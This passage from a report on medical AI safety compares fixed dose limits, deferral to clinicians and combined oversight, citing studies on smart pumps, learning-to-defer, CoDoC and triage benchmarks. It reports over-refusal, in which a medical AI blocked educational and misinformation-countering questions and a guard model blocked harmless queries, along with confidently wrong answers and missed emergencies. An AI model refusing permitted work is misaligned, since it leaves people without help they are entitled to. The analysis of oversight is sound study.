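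*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) gives a better idea of what hard limits stop. Over three years at an intensive care unit for newborns, the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, in more than 370,000 infusion starts. Some of the attempted doses were many times the maximum, the largest 29 times. The team examined 20 of the blocks and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing quickly before treatment.

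Nurses also ran about 13% of infusions in a basic mode that skips the dose limits, partly because the software's list lacked many of the fluids they used. Only 60% of the drugs and fluids on the list had a hard maximum. So although the hard limits held every time they applied, many infusions were not protected by one.

A simulation gives some support to using hard limits alone. *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010) compared types of infusion pump in a mock hospital ward. Its results suggest that pumps with safety software may reduce errors if all the dose limits are hard, or if nurses also scan bar codes. However, a dose limit cannot detect that a pump is attached to the wrong patient.

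### Tests on medical language models

Language models need separate checks because they do not apply safety information reliably. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models on 2,443 simulated consultations that contained a drug interaction or a contraindication, meaning a condition that makes a drug unsafe for the patient. The models did worst when the risk was implied rather than stated.

Wu and colleagues tested their checks on five models, using invented cases and cases based on hospital records. Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the safety rules in 11–16% of cases, and Qwen 7B, a small model, broke them in 65–70%. When the software withheld failing answers and told the user to consult a clinician instead, no model broke the rules in more than 6% of cases. On the invented cases, a version that blocked every violation without attempting repairs withheld 81% of Qwen's answers and 10.5%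 of Sonnet's. A version that attempted repairs released 21.5% of Qwen's answers and 99.5% of Sonnet's.

The test also supports the claim that rules keep working when a model changes. After the researchers retrained a small model on safety examples, its violation rate without the checks rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, mostly because it had stopped filling in the form properly. With the checks on, the rate stayed close to zero.

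However, a violation in this study mostly means breaking a rule the software enforces, so a low rate after enforcement is unsurprising and does not show that the released answers were medically sound. An emergency physician reviewed 50 cases without knowing what the software had decided, and judged 5 of the 30 released answers to be potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, and none of the five answers had broken a rule. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

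The physician found none of the 20 withheld cases harmful but said that all lacked critical information. These ratings are weak evidence of how often the system wrongly refused, because the physician saw only the message that replaced each answer. Some of the withheld answers may have been good.

*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) gives a clearer example of over-refusal, from a company's own medical AI. The system had to check a short table of dangerous combinations, such as pregnancy and drugs in lisinopril's class, before it wrote a prescription or a discharge leaflet. When the developers extended the check to every kind of task, the score on a 50-case sample of a medical benchmark fell by 13.8 percentage points. The AI had begun to refuse educational questions and requests for help countering misinformation because they mentioned drugs. The developers solved this by limiting the check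 to documents that tell a patient or clinician what to do.

Walusimbi and colleagues tested their screen on 21 requests and reported no errors. It refused 9 and let 12 through. Twenty-one requests are too few to rule out a serious problem. A screen that wrongly refused one in ten legitimate requests would still let all 12 through more than a quarter of the time.

Designers can replace the fixed rules with a second model trained to recognise dangerous requests, but this creates the same trade-off. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared several such models on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the harmful questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions, but only 46% of the harmful ones.

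Some wrong refusals happen because a check uses only the words, not information about the patient. *MedGuardBench* (2026) found that checking models trained with patients' profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than similar models trained without them, and raised far fewer false alarms. It concludes that medication safety needs a check tailored to the patient instead of a fixed rule. But a fixed rule can also use patient data, as a ban on lisinopril in pregnancy does. The finding is evidence against rules that ignore the patient, but it doesn't show whether a trained model would be better than a well-written rule that uses the same data.

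### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

The main objection to putting fixed limits first is that a rule covers only the harms that someone foresaw and could express in the available data. Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2008), in *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, searched the records of 4,604 critically ill adults at two hospitals and found 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only 4 involved an error that the programmable pumps' safety features addressed, and 2 of those happened after the hospitals had installed the pumps.

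Even among the 29 injuries that involved overdoses, most did not match what the pumps checked. Many of the others came from inaction. In 37% of the cases, staff had failed to monitor for a possible problem, and in 45% they had failed to act once a problem appeared. The overdue potassium test is the same kind of failure. The pumps in this study were early models with few rules, and the researchers thought added features might prevent more injuries. But no rule can use the bruise on an elderly patient's arm until someone records it. This also limits Santoro's proposal to build the cues people use into the model.

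A bad rule also harms more people than a bad reviewer does. Applying the same test to everyone is fair only if the test is sound. If an aid programme set its income threshold too low, it would exclude every family that earned more than the threshold but still needed aid.

Supporters of fixed limits reply that emergency exceptions and regular revision can reduce these harms. The Pennsylvania trial shows that an exception is not enough by itself. Clinicians could bypass the block with a phone call, yet four patients still went without treatment they needed. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts. A designer could have the software call a pharmacist automatically, so an urgent order would not depend on a busy clinician making the call. An exception that anyone can invoke with one click would turn the limit into a soft alert, so someone other than the person placing the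 order should have to approve the exception.

Revision has a better record. Adding one clause to narrow the scope of the check solved the over-refusal that Cruz and Rey-Blanco found. The newborn unit revised its drug list four or five times a year and was adding the fluids that nurses had found missing. But revision depends on hearing about mistakes. An overdose that gets through may lead to an incident report, while a wrong block that keeps a patient from ever receiving a drug may go unreported unless the software logs it and somebody follows up.

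### How strict a limit should be

Suppose that a share *p* of the outputs that a rule stops are truly wrong. If releasing a wrong output does harm *h*, and delaying a sound one does harm *c*, blocking does more good than harm when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + h)

If a wrong release is nine times as harmful as a needless delay, the block is worthwhile when more than one in ten of the outputs it stops are wrong. If the two are equally harmful, more than half must be wrong. The comparison should be with the next-best safeguard, so *h* should include only harm that a soft alert or a pharmacist's call would not have prevented.

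By this standard, the limits on the newborns' pumps are easy to defend. Three-quarters of the blocks the team examined caught true discrepancies, a large overdose can kill a newborn, and the other blocks probably just slowed preparation of the pump. For warfarin and the antibiotic, nobody knows *p* or how many bleeds the block prevented, and the delays could have been dangerous.

A hospital can estimate *p* before it switches a rule on. The software would record what it would have blocked while staff worked as usual, and clinicians would judge those cases without being told the rule's result. Designers can also test a limit on past mistakes. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) did this for pumps in another newborn unit in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*. According to the abstract in IVTeam's *Smart infusion pump dosing limits in neonatal intensive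 care*, they tested the dose limits on simulated cases built from two years of reported errors. Such tests show whether a limit would stop known errors, but a designer would need to add ordinary, correct doses to learn how often it would stop those too.

The relative size of *h* and *c* is partly a value judgment, for example about how many delayed treatments are acceptable to prevent one serious bleed. Santoro regards such choices as policy decisions that need democratic accountability. Once officials have made that choice, the most informative evidence would come from a randomised trial that compares a block with a soft alert or a phone call and counts injuries from both wrong releases and wrong refusals. The Pennsylvania trial monitored delays but did not count bleeds.

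## The view that AI should handle routine cases and pass on the rest

When a fixed limit blocks an order, someone still has to decide what the patient should get instead, and few people are qualified to do it. Because of that shortage, supporters of deferral would let the AI adviser finish routine cases alone, as Jia and colleagues propose, and send the others to a person. They argue that most requests are routine, and that a physician who has just approved two hundred ordinary blood-pressure prescriptions has less attention left for the patient who takes a potassium supplement.

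Review does the most good where the AI is likely to be wrong and the person is likely to be right. In the invented service described earlier, an AI adviser handles 10,000 cases a week and gets 300 wrong, and a trigger flags 2,000 cases that include 180 of the errors. A physician reviewing the flagged cases would see errors in 9% of them, compared with 3% in a random sample. The 8,000 unflagged cases contain the other 120 errors, a rate of 1.5%. This example assumes that the trigger finds errors at three times the rate of random selection, and much of the dispute is about whether real triggers can do this.

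### When to hand a case over

Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, whoever makes it, and a review costs *c*. For one particular case, the AI's chance of error is *p* and the person's is *q*. If the AI decides, the expected cost is p × L. If the person decides, it is the cost of the review plus q × L. Handing the case over is therefore cheaper when

p × L > c + q × L, or equivalently p > q + c / L

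If an error costs 100, a review costs 3 and human reviewers err 2% of the time, handing over a case has an expected cost of 3 + (2% × 100) = 5. The AI should therefore pass on any case in which its own chance of error is above 5%. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical renewal requests.

| Request | AI's chance of error | Physician's chance of error | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the physician decides |
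|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable patient, recent normal tests | 1% | 2% | 1 | 5 |
| Potassium test overdue | 8% | 2% | 8 | 5 |
| Records that contradict each other | 20% | 19% | 20 | 22 |

In the last row, the AI keeps the case even though this is where it is most likely to make a mistake. A physician working from the same contradictory records would do hardly any better, too little to justify the review. This patient needs more information, such as from a phone call or a new blood test, but the rule doesn't include an option to get it.

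The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the loss from an error is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 2.3%, and if the loss is 10, it rises to 32%. A service that used one threshold for every drug would pass on too many harmless requests and too few dangerous ones. When a service has fewer reviewers than the rule requires, it has to raise the threshold.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

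C. K. Chow developed an early version of this rule, the reject option, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a machine passes on a case when its chance of error exceeds a fixed penalty for doing so. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, point out that the rule does not account for what happens to the case afterward. With a fixed penalty of 5, the machine would hand over the contradictory records as well as the overdue test.

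*Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also considers how well the person performs. The system uses past cases to learn where people do better than the AI, and it defers when the expected saving is at least the cost of calling on a person. If the AI is already built, this rule is the same as the one derived above.

A designer who can still change the AI may do better by training it and its deferral rule together. Suppose half of all cases involve kidney patients and half involve thyroid patients. Physicians get 2% of kidney cases and 15% of thyroid cases wrong. A small model trained by itself gets 10% of each kind wrong, so it is best to send the kidney patients to physicians and leave the thyroid patients to the AI, for an average error rate of 6%. If the designer trains the model knowing that physicians will take the kidney patients, the model can specialise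 in thyroid cases. If that cuts its thyroid error rate to 4%, the average falls to 3%, even though the model may be useless for kidney patients.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, put this in mathematical form. The AI gives an answer m(X) from the data it has, X. The person gives an answer h(Z) from what they know, Z, which may include things the AI has no access to, such as a bruise. The deferral rule r(X) equals 1 if the person decides and 0 if the AI does. Training looks for the pair m and r that minimises

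P[(1 − r(X)) × m(X) + r(X) × h(Z) ≠ Y]

where Y is the right answer. This needs past cases with both a person's answer and a separately established right answer, and such data are expensive. The team therefore concentrated on linear models, which can learn from fewer cases. A linear model adds up weighted facts about a patient and compares the total with a cut-off.

Finding the best pair of model and deferral rule is hard. If a linear model can answer every past case correctly without deferring, a computer can find it quickly. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this is no longer true once a linear deferral rule is added. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless two classes of problem called NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. In their proof, the person answers "no" to everything.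 The final answer is then "yes" only where the rule leaves the case to the AI and the AI answers "yes", so training means finding two boundaries at once, a problem already known to be hard.

That result covers the worst case, and real data may be easier. The team also gave an exact method for datasets of moderate size. For each past case, let t be 1 if the AI is wrong and r be 1 if the rule defers. The AI's contribution to the error count is (1 − r) × t, a product that is awkward for standard software to handle. Because t and r are each either 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which a designer can write as linear constraints. A commercial solver can then find the linear pair with the fewest errors on the training cases, if no case lies too close to either boundary. A designer can also cap the share of cases that go to people, or require equal error rates for different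 groups of patients. For larger datasets, the team offered an approximate training method.

### CoDoC's screening results

Hospitals often cannot retrain the AI they buy, because the manufacturer or the regulator has locked it. CoDoC, a system built mainly by researchers at Google, works without retraining the AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC needs only the locked AI's confidence score for each past image, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each possible score, and smooths the estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is more likely to be right.

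The table gives some of the results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the method flags, and specificity is the share of people without it that the method clears.

| Screening test | People alone (sensitivity / specificity) | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays, UK, two readers and an arbiter | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| Breast X-rays, a New York hospital, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
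| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, Dhaka, third of five AI products | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

In the UK data, which covered 25,856 women, CoDoC would have cut the number called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The New York test included only about 30 cancers, so its sensitivity figures are rough.

CoDoC improved on three of the five tuberculosis products. For the other two, the team checked whether any deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and gave the system an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, but found almost no improvement. Those two products were much better than the radiologists, and their scores were not useful for identifying the cases in which a radiologist would have been right. A hospital can run the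 same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

All of this was a simulation on old records. It used the readers' past opinions and assumed that these would not change if the readers were told that an AI had passed them the case.

### Kinds of trigger

CoDoC relies on the AI's confidence, but other things can trigger a handover too. The table shows how six triggers might send the lisinopril request to a physician.

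| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The record shows no potassium test in the past year | Covers only dangers that someone foresaw |
| Model confidence | The AI puts its chance of being right below 95% | Lets through errors made with high confidence |
| Disagreement | Five runs give three "renew" and two "do not renew" | The AI may repeat the same mistake every time |
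| Unfamiliar input | The patient is 19, and nearly all past patients were over 50 | An ordinary-looking case can still be wrong |
| Conformal method | The method cannot rule out either answer | The guarantee holds on average and for similar patients |
| Request by a person | A pharmacist measures high blood pressure and asks for a physician | Someone has to notice the problem and ask |

Stated rules are the easiest to inspect, and they apply however confident the AI is. The UK health service's NHS 111 symptom checker uses such rules. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both sent a patient with acute angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency, to hospital, but the NHS 111 checker did not. It told the patient to speak to an NHS 111 nurse, who could have corrected the mistake. The test included only five emergencies, too few to show reliably how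 often this happens.

Disagreement among an AI's answers is useful when the AI gives no trustworthy confidence score. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that keeps the different instructions a language model learned in successive rounds of training, combines the prescriptions they lead to, and uses how much they agree to decide when to defer. Querying a model several times, however, multiplies the computing bill.

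Disagreement between an AI and people can be a misleading guide to what the AI should pass on. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied how to pass on parts of a case instead of the whole. Language models scored 3,408 research papers on ten aspects, and a rule chose three aspects for people to score. With those human scores, predictions of the final verdict were almost as good as with human scores on all ten. Rules that chose aspects by disagreement did substantially worse. An AI that always scores half a point too high disagrees with people constantly, but subtracting half a point corrects it. People add more where their judgments vary in ways that the AI's scores don't follow. A language model derived the human scores from old reviews, so the results are probably optimistic. Still, a renewal service could use the same idea to ask a physician one question about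 potassium instead of sending the whole file.

Conformal methods come with a mathematical guarantee. One common version works as follows:

1. The designer collects past cases with known right answers that the AI did not train on. Each case gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the AI gave to the right answer.
2. For *n* cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the designer ranks the scores from the smallest and takes number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 95th score.
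3. For a new patient, the software scores every possible answer in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
4. If one answer remains, the AI acts on it. If several remain, or none, the case goes to a person.

The method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that the answers it keeps include the right one. The guarantee assumes that the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, as if all of them had been drawn in random order from the same pool. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that the guarantee is weaker than it appears when the clinical population changes.

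Even with the right population, the guarantee does not apply separately to the cases that the AI decides alone. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests and the AI drops the right answer in 50 of them, a miss rate of 5%. If the AI decides only the 400 requests left with a single answer, all 50 errors could be among them, and it would be wrong in 12.5% of the cases it decided.

A request by a patient or pharmacist needs no estimate from the AI, and it can bring in facts missing from the record. Like an appeal, it protects only people who know that something is wrong.

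### Deciding, asking or deferring

The cases with contradictory records in the first table needed more information, but a system that can only decide or defer cannot ask for it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that gave language models this third option. Each model saw 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence on 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases, for 200 situations in total. The models did not know how much evidence was missing. They could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the patient to a clinician.

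| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when they had all the evidence, they differed on 37 of the 50 patients, and Qwen asked for more information in half of them although none was left. Some of the variation may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models at their defaults. But swapping one of these models for another could make a service's deferral rate many times higher or lower for the same patients.

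Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the fact Qwen requested with one drawn at random from the same patient's record. Qwen named a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after seeing the requested fact, against 57.1% after a random one. It named the right diagnosis in 43.8% of situations with the requested fact and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. When it named a diagnosis, it was right about two-thirds of the time either way. The requested facts may therefore have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

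They also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, to decide or abstain.

| Outcome over 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra option removed 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, mostly by passing the patient to a clinician, but it also removed 43 of Qwen's 105 correct ones. The total number of wrong diagnoses barely changed, because at least 12 new ones appeared in other cases. The benefit was clearest when all the evidence was available, where wrong diagnoses fell from 9 of 50 to 2.

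The systems can be roughly compared using the earlier penalties of 100 for each wrong diagnosis and 5 for each patient referred to a person. The two-option system's total penalty is 3,515 and the three-option system's is 3,460. The difference is under 2% and depends on two diagnoses. If clinicians erred more than 2% of the time on these patients, the two-option system could easily have the lower total.

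Yang and Wu could count wrong diagnoses, but they could not say whether a particular deferral was sensible, because nobody had established which of the 200 situations a model should have passed on. The study also used synthetic patients and permitted only one question, which makes it very different from a real consultation.

### How well confidence tracks error

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers removed information from medical questions and asked annotators whether a model should decline to answer. When models declined, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. But models declined only 13% of the questions that the annotators thought they should. Both percentages are imprecise because they could come from as few as seven refusals, but the gap between them is very large. A deferral trigger with the same weakness would rarely send physicians cases unnecessarily, but it would miss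 most of the cases they needed to see.

The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical cases, so the only sound response was to choose none of the diagnoses. GPT-5.2 did so in more than half of the cases when the option rejected the other answers outright, but in only 25% when it was worded as "I don't know". Across the models tested, an option worded as a request for help, the closest to a deferral, was chosen less often than chance. Adding "ask a clinician if unsure" to a model's instructions is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

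A model can also give a confidence score with each answer, and a service can defer whenever the score is low. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this on eight openly available models that read both images and text. The models classified single slices from brain scans by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence score for each answer. For patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold. No threshold brought the error rate among the remaining answers down to 5% for any of the models. With an error limit of 10%, one model could answer for 24.4% of the slices and the others for at most 2.5%. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, gave an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the abnormal slices.

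Recalibrating the confidence scores would not solve this, because changing every "95%" to "60%" leaves the cases ranked in the same order. Deferral depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported a tumour and when it reported one that was not there.

These models were fairly small, and they were given a single slice, which is less than a radiologist would use. The largest commercial models might do better. But even a larger model could still be confidently wrong when information is missing. If the lisinopril patient never mentions her potassium supplement, renewal looks safe on every fact the AI has, so high confidence is reasonable. A rule that flags overdue blood tests would still catch her case.

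### Missed emergencies

For an AI that advises patients directly, telling someone to see a doctor or go to hospital is a form of deferral. Recommending less urgent care than the patient needs is usually called *under-triage*. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the service recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department.

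That figure comes from only four written cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma cases. In another 128 responses, to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the service made no such errors.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the same four cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, which forced them to pick a letter from A to D. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they used the rewritten cases but again required a letter. Every free answer counted as under-triage recommended care within a day or two, and many of these told the patient to check something, such as blood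 glucose, and go to hospital if it was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers depended on such a condition and 37% asked the patient a question.

Scoring a question as a final decision makes little sense, so neither the 52% nor the 17% is a good estimate of how often patients would be harmed. A better test would script the patient's replies and score the advice at the end of the conversation, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. The symptom-only asthma case was rated less than an emergency in most answers under every format, but the physician who audited the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice.

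Other comparisons found lower under-triage rates, which varied widely between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) found rates of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese model.

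A finding about ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is harder to attribute to format. The banner links to a suicide helpline and is meant to appear when a user may be in danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a message from a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests don't affect whether someone needs a helpline. The trigger failed because of a detail that its designers could have varied in tests beforehand.

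### New populations and overlooked groups

A confidence threshold that works for one population can fail for another. In the brain-scan study, Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it reported a tumour than when it reported none. Most slices from the glioma patients were abnormal, so the confident answers were right more often. For the healthy volunteers, every report of a tumour was a false alarm, so the confident answers were the wrong ones. For these volunteers, a service that deferred low-confidence cases would have passed on the correct answers and kept the errors. Testing only on healthy volunteers would also have favoured models that rarely report tumours, including one that missed nearly every lesion in the glioma patients.

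Populations also change while a service is running. Punzi and colleagues list seasonal variation and biased sampling among the causes. If a renewal service started with office workers and later took on nursing homes, its patients would be older, take more medicines and have worse kidney function, but its threshold would stay the same.

Some groups may get worse protection from the start. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that use intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient has. They measured how well the models ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that combined records and X-rays scored 0.739 when it answered every case. When it deferred uncertain cases, its score averaged 0.705 over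 the range of thresholds, although deferral should have raised it. The model was overconfident on conditions that were rare in its training data, so it kept cases it should have passed on.

The usual summary of calibration is an average, which hid the problem because a model looks well calibrated if it correctly rules out a rare disease in thousands of healthy patients. When the researchers gave rare conditions more weight in training, the score with deferral rose to 0.764, even though average calibration got worse. A regulator who saw only average calibration would have preferred the less safe model.

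CoDoC is a more hopeful example. Although it had no information about age, it deferred more of the women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but CoDoC's combination of AI and human reader still did not outperform the human reader alone for this group.

### The person who receives the case

Setting the deferral rule also requires knowing the person's error rate, which can change when people are told that an AI has deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the next six, some saw all of an AI's predictions, while others,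 wherever a prediction was probably wrong, saw a message that the model deferred to them.

| On the predictions that the system would withhold | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians were more accurate overall when the AI withheld its wrong predictions than when it showed them. But they missed more needed treatments after a deferral than they did with no AI. Some may have assumed that a deferral on a disease meant the patient did not have it, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training could help. However, that comparison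 was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

These clinicians were wrong in 45% of the decisions passed to them, compared with 2% in the worked example. With the same costs, the threshold for handing over would be 48% instead of 5%. Deferring was still right in this experiment because the researchers knew the diagnoses and withheld predictions that were nearly all wrong. A real service does not know the diagnoses in advance. If it takes its human error rate from physicians who worked without AI, it will set the threshold too low and pass on cases in which people do no better than the machine.

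### Setting and auditing thresholds locally

Supporters can reply that most of these failures come from thresholds chosen elsewhere, for other patients. A hospital or agency can measure the AI's errors and its own staff's errors on local cases, use the results to set a threshold, and check it regularly. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this with a breast-screening AI on an American population it had not been trained on. The AI alone did clearly worse there. After the team tuned the deferral system on local cases, the combination beat both the AI and the local readers, with 55% fewer human readings.

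An audit has to include cases that the AI decided alone, because otherwise no one sees its errors in them. Utah's pilot reports its deferral rate, but that rate cannot show whether the right cases went to a person. If auditors check 60 randomly chosen cases that the AI decided alone and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, they would need about 300 cases without an error. Each group of patients needs its own sample, because a random sample of all patients would have to include about 15,000 cases to contain 300 from a group that makes up 2% of patients.

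The auditors also need a better source of information than the file the AI used. If the patient never mentioned her supplement, someone who rereads the lisinopril request will find nothing wrong, but a blood test would reveal the problem.

Local tuning cannot fix a trigger whose signal carries too little information. On the glioma scans, no threshold brought any model's errors down to 5%, and for the two best tuberculosis products, rules based on the confidence score offered a negligible gain at best. In these cases, a service has to rely on stated rules, send every case to a person or, if the AI makes fewer errors than people do, let it decide alone. Patients whose record lacks a needed test should get the test or go to a person, whatever the AI's confidence score.

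A randomised trial could settle much of the remaining uncertainty. A renewal service could randomly assign requests to full physician review or to deferral, with everyone involved knowing which system was in use. Researchers would then count dangerous laboratory results, hospital admissions and interrupted treatments in both groups. They would have to include patients whose requests the AI decided alone, and report their results separately by age, illness and language. If those patients did as well as similar patients under full review, the case for deferral would be strong. If the AI had been highly confident about most of those who came to harm, adjusting the confidence threshold would not make the service safe.

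## The view that all three should be used together

The argument for combining the safeguards is that each can catch mistakes the others miss. When an AI adviser is confident and wrong, a confidence threshold lets the mistake through, but a fixed rule about overdue blood tests may still catch it. Designers can write rules against the harms they foresee, triggers can pick out doubtful cases, and people can judge what neither a rule nor a trigger can express. In the lisinopril service, a rule would cover pregnancy, a trigger would cover overdue potassium tests, and a physician would handle a patient whose wishes had changed.

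Supporters also expect to need less review over time. In a new service, physicians would start by approving every output. If they found few mistakes, they would move to reviewing outputs afterward, and later to reviewing only a sample, while the fixed limits and triggers stayed in place. This would keep patients from depending on an untested AI without requiring physicians to approve routine renewals forever. The plan works only to the extent that the safeguards miss different errors and the early reviews are a fair test of the AI.

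### An interviewer that may not give advice

g-AMIE is a research system from Google that interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built it around one prohibition. During the interview, it may not give a patient a diagnosis of her own case or recommend a treatment, test, referral or change of habits for her. A physician must approve any such advice before she sees it. A consultation runs as follows:

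1. A dialogue program takes the patient's history until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then asks questions that help to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it summarises the conversation and lets the patient correct it.
2. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and can remove individual advice.
3. A third program writes a medical note in four parts (what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan) and drafts a message to the patient.
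4. The overseeing physician reads the note beside the full transcript, and can edit the note and the draft message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The ban on advice is a softer constraint than a dose ceiling, because it depends on a language model to recognise advice in free text. The lock on the final message is a harder constraint, because under this design the AI cannot send its plan without the physician's authorisation. Every patient's case goes to a physician, so the deferral rate is 100%, and physicians can save time only by spending less of it on each case.

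The team tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. They randomly assigned consultations to g-AMIE or to one of two control groups: primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice, or nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both control groups followed g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians, who had supervised colleagues before, then reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both control groups.

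g-AMIE outperformed both groups on most measures, including the quality of the interview, the summary, the diagnoses and the plan. It was also better at keeping to the ban on advice. The decisions that emerged after the physicians' edits were better when g-AMIE had done the interview, and the overseeing physicians preferred working with it. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they were more used to interviews of this kind and had more years of practice on average.

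Overseeing g-AMIE also took physicians less time than conducting a whole consultation. But the consultation times came from earlier research, so this comparison was not randomized.

Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study does not reproduce existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. A physician normally explains and advises during the conversation, and the control groups had to follow a routine designed for an AI. The AI might also do better with a newer model, since the team built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is several generations old.

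The choice of control groups is a bigger limitation for the argument about combining safeguards. All three groups worked under the ban and had an overseer, so the trial compares interviewers and cannot show how many errors the ban or the overseer prevented.

In one of the team's published examples, the AI's note fell short of the expected standard because it did not mention that the patient's next steps might require hospital care. Nothing in such a note is false, so an overseeing physician would find the problem only by asking what the note should have contained.

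### What Utah's agreement allows

Utah has used a similar combination with real patients. The state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the renewal service opened in January 2026.

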